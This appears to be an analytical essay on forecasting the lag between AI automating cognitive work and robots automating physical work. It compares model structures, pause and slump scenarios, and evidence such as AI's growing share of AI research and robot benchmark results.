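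The first version is closer to the truth if AI drives progress in robotics before cognitive automation. Cotra thinks it does. She attributes current progress in robots to large models, plenty of data and learning by imitation, which she also credits for progress in language models. If she is right, a world with faster AI progress would also have better robots when cognitive work is automated. Factory growth may depend on AI too. Few buyers currently need humanoids for productive work, so output might stop doubling long before 2035 if the software disappointed them. Gearboxes and joints are more likely to improve independently of AI, since their makers don't learn much from better language models today.

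The AI Futures simulation leaves out hardware research, hardware production and automation of the wider economy. Eli Lifland, one of its developers, adjusts for this by hand. He thinks these steps take longer than software research but could still make a substantial difference within a year. Partly for that reason, he raises the chance that superintelligence arrives within three years of coding being fully automated from the model's 43% up to 60%. He expects the omitted steps to matter most in worlds where software can't improve itself fast enough on its own. There, progress in the physical economy would partly make up for slow software progress, which weakens the link between slow AI and a long lag.

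Uncertainty about when AGI arrives can affect the calendar date of physical automation more than the choice of structure does. Binder writes that nobody knows whether AGI will come in 2030 or 2050, and that next to this "a few years of diffusion is a rounding error". This is reasonable for the date, but it doesn't apply to the length of the lag.

Adding detail to a model can also make its forecasts sensitive to individual parameters. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), one of the 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model can move the predicted date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. This parameter controls whether each doubling in the length of task that AI can complete gets easier than the last. METR's researcher considers the model too sensitive to it and proposes a simpler model with eight parameters. Deriving the robotics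 lag carries a similar risk, because β can change the answer by years and nobody has estimated it for robots.

### A pause, an investment slump and harder robots

Three unfavorable scenarios for robotics show how differently the structures behave. Each starts on the day cognitive work is automated and already includes the hundredfold increase in AI research.

- In the pause, governments stop AI companies from improving their models and stop anyone from using AI in research for three years.
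- In the slump, investment is lower, so robot output doubles every 20 months instead of every 12. This is Binder's figure for an automated economy that reinvests half its output. New chips also add to the stock at 30% a year instead of 50%.
- In the third case, robots have to become eight times as good instead of four. For the compute threshold, k is ten times higher.

| Structure | No bad news | Three-year pause | Investment slump | Harder robots |
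|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lag | 13.6 years | 13.6 years | 13.6 years | 13.6 years |
| Compute threshold, in sequence | 10.3 years | 13.3 years | 14.0 years | 11.7 years |
| Research-driven, in sequence | 7.5 years | 9.8 years | 10.8 years | 9.9 years |
| Research-driven, overlapping | 6.7 years | 6.7 years | 9.9 years | 6.7 years |

None of them changes the fixed lag. The pause adds a full three years to the lag in the compute-threshold model, because effective compute stops growing. It adds only 2.3 years in the sequential research-driven model, because human engineers keep improving robots during the pause. If the stages overlap and the pause doesn't affect the factories, it adds nothing. A narrower pause that stopped training of new models but let existing AIs do research would leave both research-driven lags unchanged, because the example assumes a single jump in AI labor that has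 already happened.

If a pause delayed cognitive automation by three years, physical automation would also come three years later with a fixed lag. If the lag instead depended on robot production, and factories kept doubling their output during the pause, the fleet would be complete on its original date and the lag would be three years shorter.

Of the three, only the slump causes delay when design and production overlap. Binder's results for the whole economy show a similar but smaller effect. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, energy output takes 4.3 years to double if people save half of what the economy produces and construction takes half a year. If they save only 30%, it takes 5.3 years, and if construction also takes a full year, it takes 6.7. Binder finds that converting existing buildings and equipment to make up for the missing investment would save a few months at most, because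 most are still in use or are the wrong kind, such as housing.

If robots are harder to design, the lag grows by 2.3 years in the sequential research-driven model but stays the same in the overlapping one, where the longer design stage still fits within the time production takes. The overlapping model's estimate is too low if the difficulty is in the hands, because a robot with Tesla's current hands could need three times as many gearboxes. If that reduced first-year output to a third of a million robots, the production lag would rise from 6.7 years to 8.2. Denain and Rivière expect the earliest demand to come from warehouses, logistics and light manufacturing, where robots can use simpler hands. A gearbox shortage would then mainly affect the later part of the build-out, when robots take over the remaining manual work.

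Lee expects robots to need much more than an eightfold improvement. His forecast implies a design stage of 30 to 40 years after allowing for production. If robots improve at 20% a year, a 30-year design stage means they must become about 400 times as good. With a β of 3.1, a hundredfold increase in research shortens those 30 years to about 22.6. A single hundredfold jump can save at most about 7.4 years at this β, however hard the problem is, because research effort would have grown that much anyway in that time. With a β of 0.2, the same increase shortens the 30 years to about seven months. Someone who accepts the research-driven structure can therefore still expect a wait of decades, as Lee does, if robotics research gets harder about as quickly as research in the economy as a whole.

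## Has robotics sped up as AI has taken on more research?

In 2026, AI companies began to publish measurements of how much research their AI does, so forecasters can start to check the models of the robotics lag against data. As AI does more of the research, robots should improve faster if AI research labor drives robotics, and at the same rate as before if robotics follows its own trend.

If robots were improving twice as fast as before, that would support a model in which AI research drives progress in robotics, even if that progress were still slow. A steady rate of improvement, however fast, would support treating robotics as a separate trend.

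Other forecast structures are harder to test this way. A compute-threshold model also predicts faster progress in robotics, because AI research raises effective compute. A model with a constant delay of L years predicts nothing about robots until cognitive automation arrives, so data from 2026 can't contradict it.

### How much research is AI doing?

Anthropic found that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task if it can complete most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any of the work. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company graded the work from Slack messages and other work records, using a scale that Epoch AI developed.

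Anthropic assessed its own product using its own records, so the 26% is hard for outsiders to check. Its stock market filing is consistent with that figure. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Claude wrote more than 90% of code contributions in September. Anthropic's internal use of Claude, valued at customer prices, rose more than 250-fold between January and September.

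Research effort has grown much less than 250-fold. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that Anthropic's AI agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for people to respond. Some of the extra AI use may also go to work that nobody would have bothered to do before.

OpenAI, also measuring its own product, announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. By this it means a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

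*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates how strongly better AI speeds up AI research. It measures AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or computing power, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

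They roughly estimate the return at 9% per point since coding agents appeared, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. At that rate, a ten-point gain would make research about 2.4 times as productive, compared with 4 times at the threshold. They think the return has been rising and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon. Even a return below the threshold speeds up research, so robotics could still benefit.

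All these figures concern AI research, and robotics labs may use AI much less. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI could become much better at narrow tasks, such as optimizing AI training, without improving as much at other valuable work. In that case, Claude could lead most of Anthropic's research while robotics labs benefited little.

They calculate the strength of a feedback loop by multiplying the strengths of its links, and a forecaster can do the same for the path from AI to robots. If a 1% improvement in AI raises effective robotics research effort by 0.5%, and 1% more effort speeds up progress by 0.5%, then the improvement in AI speeds up robotics progress by only 0.25%.

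### How large should the effect be by now?

Even if the research-driven model is right, AI's effect on robotics so far should be small. Suppose robotics labs used AI as heavily as Anthropic does, and AI fully took over 26% of their research tasks. This assumption overstates AI's role, because people still supervise the tasks that Claude leads. If the remaining tasks are strong complements, research effort rises at most 1.35-fold when people stay in their old jobs and at most 1.83-fold when they move to the remaining work.

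If robots had been improving by 20% a year and λ were 1, their rate of improvement would jump to between 27% and 37%. A year later, robots would be 5% to 17% better than on the old trend, depending on β and on whether people moved.

An improvement that small is hard to detect. Suppose a robot's success rate on a fixed set of tasks would have risen from 50% to 55% in a year, but faster research raised it to 57% instead. Researchers would need about 9,700 trials at each of the two higher rates to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. The robot experiments described earlier often used 10 to 18 trials per task.

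The extra research also takes time to improve robots. The robot hand in the earlier example takes 30 weeks to develop. If AI had started leading a quarter of the work on it in August 2026, the finished hand would appear around March 2027. Seeing no acceleration in late 2026 is therefore little reason to reject the research-driven model.

### What else could make robots improve faster?

A forecaster could easily credit AI research labor with an acceleration it didn't cause, as AI's own record shows. METR (2026) tracks AI's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the software tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. The time horizon doubled every 196 days over the whole period since 2019 but every 89 days since 2024. Yet Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research as late as February 2026, so AI-led research can't explain most of the speedup. In *Are the last 3 months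 the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggests that an unusually large increase in training compute may explain one recent jump in AI's performance. He thinks AI helps researchers get clearly more done, but he doubts the gain is big enough to speed up progress much.

Investment could produce the same false signal in robotics. If companies hire more engineers to work on robots, robots improve faster without help from AI. Coefficient Giving's research note, *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, reports that commercial and military markets are pulling investment into the field but gives no amounts. Even complete funding records wouldn't be enough to correct for this, because companies can spend the money on factories or marketing. A forecaster would need to know how many people were doing research and how many robots they had for testing.

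Investors may also be funding robotics because AI has impressed them. AI progress would then speed up robotics through money rather than through AI research labor. Faster AI progress would still shorten the lag, but a research-driven model that included only AI research labor would be wrong about the cause and probably about the size of the effect.

Robots can also improve because their developers adopt better language and vision models. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) finds that every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks starts from a model pretrained on broad data. Several build on models that already understand images and text. A new version of such a model could make a robot better at recognizing a dirty plate without any new robotics research.

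Developers may also be able to speed up progress by using more computing power. Coefficient Giving cites an Epoch AI finding that the largest models for robotic manipulation use about 1% of the training compute of frontier AI models in other fields. A robotics company could therefore increase its compute about a hundredfold by spending more, without new ideas from AI researchers. Coefficient Giving thinks data limits progress more than compute does, so the gain from compute alone might be modest.

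Cheaper parts let labs collect data faster. If the price of a robot arm halves, a lab with the same budget can buy twice as many arms and record twice as many attempts a day. This gain is due to AI research only if AI helped make the arms cheaper.

Companies also choose which results to publish. A robot that succeeds 10% of the time needs ten attempts, on average, to produce one good video, and one that succeeds half the time needs two, but viewers can't tell the difference from the video. Rivière and Denain add that most demonstrations show robots fine-tuned for particular tasks and settings, and they advise against assuming that a robot can handle new objects or rooms unless someone has demonstrated it.

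Robots can perform much worse in outside tests than in companies' own demonstrations. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports Stanford's finding that robots fail roughly 88% of household tasks. If published results shift from careful tests to the best videos, robotics will appear to speed up even if the robots don't improve.

### What do the measurements of robots show?

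Self-driving is one of the few areas of robotics with several years of data. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) measured time horizons on nine benchmarks. The horizon was doubling every two to six months on software, math and science questions, but about every 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software. Over two years, a horizon that doubles every four months grows 64-fold, while Tesla's would grow about 2.3-fold.

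METR used surveys and tracking apps in which Tesla drivers report how far they travel before they have to take over. It converted the distances to times by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. Drivers may turn the self-driving software on only where they expect it to work, which would inflate the results. METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo doesn't publish the data needed to include it.

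The gap between doubling times of 4 and 20 months shows that robotics was improving more slowly than software, which is consistent with both a fixed delay and one that depends on AI research. METR found steady exponential growth or slight acceleration in every field it examined. Its comparison came out in July 2025, before AI led much research, so it is only a baseline. If Tesla's horizon keeps doubling every 20 months, it will grow 2.8-fold in the next 30 months. If AI research cuts the doubling time to ten months, the horizon will grow eightfold over the same period, and that difference would be visible even in noisy data.

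Manipulation has no comparable series, but Holson's household challenges suggest that it is improving faster than experts expected. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, posted in September 2025, he set robots 15 tasks and wrote that making robots truly general and useful would require new techniques. By late December, Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of the tasks, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. Holson wrote in his follow-up, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, that this was about 15 months sooner than he had expected.

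In *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), Physical Intelligence reports that it measured an average success rate of 52% for the robots. On average, they got 72% of the way through a task. Holson allowed them up to ten times as long as a person would take.

The company also changed some of the tasks. It claimed a gold medal for using a key, but its robot picked the key up from a table. In Holson's original version, published by IEEE Spectrum, a person drops a key ring with at least two keys into the robot's hand, and the robot must find the right key and turn it in the lock without putting the ring down. Holson still lists this version as unclaimed, along with hanging up a dress shirt, peeling an orange without a tool and getting through one kind of self-closing door.

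Physical Intelligence beat Holson's forecast by 15 months, which is weak evidence that robotics has sped up. The company fine-tuned an existing model, using less than nine hours of new data for most tasks, and says this wasn't a focused research project. Most of the necessary progress must therefore have come before Holson posted the list, and he may have underestimated what existing robots could learn. The result also came two months before the February measurement, when Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research. It is good evidence that robots can improve quickly without much AI-led research, so forecasters shouldn't attribute it to AI-led research.

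Physical Intelligence also tested whether the vision-language model it built on could explain its success. It fine-tuned a standard vision-language model on the same tasks, but without the company's earlier training on robot data. That version never succeeded and got 9% of the way through the tasks on average, so the earlier training was essential. The comparison doesn't show how much the vision-language model contributed, because the company didn't report results for a version trained on robot data without one.

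A published scaling curve would be more informative than this comparison because it would show how success changes as developers add data or computing power while keeping the method fixed. Forecasters could then subtract the improvement expected from more data alone and attribute the rest to better methods. Rivière and Denain describe a larger experiment by the Toyota Research Institute, which used 1,800 real-world and 47,000 simulated trials to compare a pretrained model with models trained for single tasks. The pretrained model did as well or better on nearly all tasks. This supports pretraining, but the experiment still compares methods at a single point in time.

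Rivière and Denain's own assessment, from February 2026, also covers only one point in time. They rated robots on 14 tasks, on a scale from "early research stage" to "production deployment", using published demonstrations, company claims and interviews. Picking up mixed items in a warehouse got the highest rating, with reliability above 99%. They rated sorting packages on a conveyor belt as ready for trials outside the lab, based on an hour of uncut video from the company Figure. Its robot handled about 95% of the packages correctly but was four times slower than a person. Assembling flat-pack furniture got the lowest rating. Rating the same tasks every year by the same rules would produce a usable series.

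Commercial trials could also become a measure of whether robotics is speeding up. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) covers a company blog post about a robot at a laundry that ran without human help 92% of the time. Physical Intelligence reported large improvements over earlier versions of its model. One figure from one site can't show whether progress is speeding up, but the company could repeat the measurement at the same laundry every few months. A rise from 92% to 96% would mean that people had to help half as often.

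*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) provides the newest series, but it measures general AI models rather than robots. Successive models controlled simulated legged robots and a robot arm, along with a real four-legged robot. The combined score rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview. When a model steered a four-legged robot through a separate walking program, scores jumped between Opus 4.1 and 4.5, stayed roughly level until 4.7, and jumped again with Mythos Preview.

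The models have large weaknesses that the combined score doesn't show. When models moved the arm directly, the best completed only 5.5% of the tasks, and no model got the humanoid to stand up from the floor. Berman and colleagues also paused the simulation while the models decided what to do, because the models would otherwise have been too slow. When a model supervised a program trained to control the arm, the pair usually did worse than the program alone, although the best models helped on tasks that the program couldn't do by itself.

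These results fit both a compute-threshold model and a research-driven model. Anthropic says the progress Claude showed in its Project Fetch robotics experiments came from general scaling, without a concerted effort to improve robotics. A compute-threshold model predicts this. But newer AI models were also better at training control programs from scratch when Berman and colleagues gave them four hours and a graphics processor. Training these programs is robotics research, so in a research-driven model, the same general improvement in AI also increases the supply of research labor.

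### What would separate the structures?

Forecasters can learn more from events that change one possible cause of progress while the others stay the same. The structures then make different predictions:

| Observation | Separate trend | Compute threshold | Research-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does more robotics research, with the same staff, budget and borrowed models | No change | No change | Robots improve faster |
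| Developers put a better general model into the same robot and do no other research | No change | Robots improve | No change |
| AI does more of the design work on hands and joints | Durability improves at the old rate | No prediction | Durability improves faster |
| Companies stop training better models but keep using existing ones for research | No change | Progress slows | The faster progress continues |

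A lab could produce the first of these observations experimentally by giving AI agents to a random half of its robotics projects and requiring every project to use the same robots and pretrained model. If the projects with agents improved their robots twice as fast, neither investment nor borrowed models could explain the difference. The trial would have to include several rounds of physical testing, or it would measure mainly how fast agents write code.

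Improvements in durability could provide unusually clear evidence, because giving a robot a better language model doesn't make its gearbox last longer. If makers had been doubling the life of an elbow joint every five years and then began doubling it every two, without hiring more engineers, that would be strong evidence that AI was speeding up the hardware research that Lee expects to be slow. Higher success rates on household tasks would be much weaker evidence.

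Pauses in AI training might provide another test. Ghaffary mentions in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training of its models in 2026. A pause would probably have to last many months to affect robots measurably, and robotics companies could still use models from other developers.

Robotics companies could also publish their own version of Anthropic's measure. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to report how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending among people, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. A robotics company would need to add the number of test robots and the hours they run. Without those figures, an outsider couldn't tell whether faster progress came from AI doing more of the research or from more test robots.

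Independent tests would help correct for selective demonstrations. *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* describes plans for humanoid challenges at a robotics conference in California on December 6–9, 2026, with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology among the partners. If the organizers repeated the same tasks each year with enough trials, the third event would be the first that could show whether progress had sped up, because two events give only one rate of improvement.
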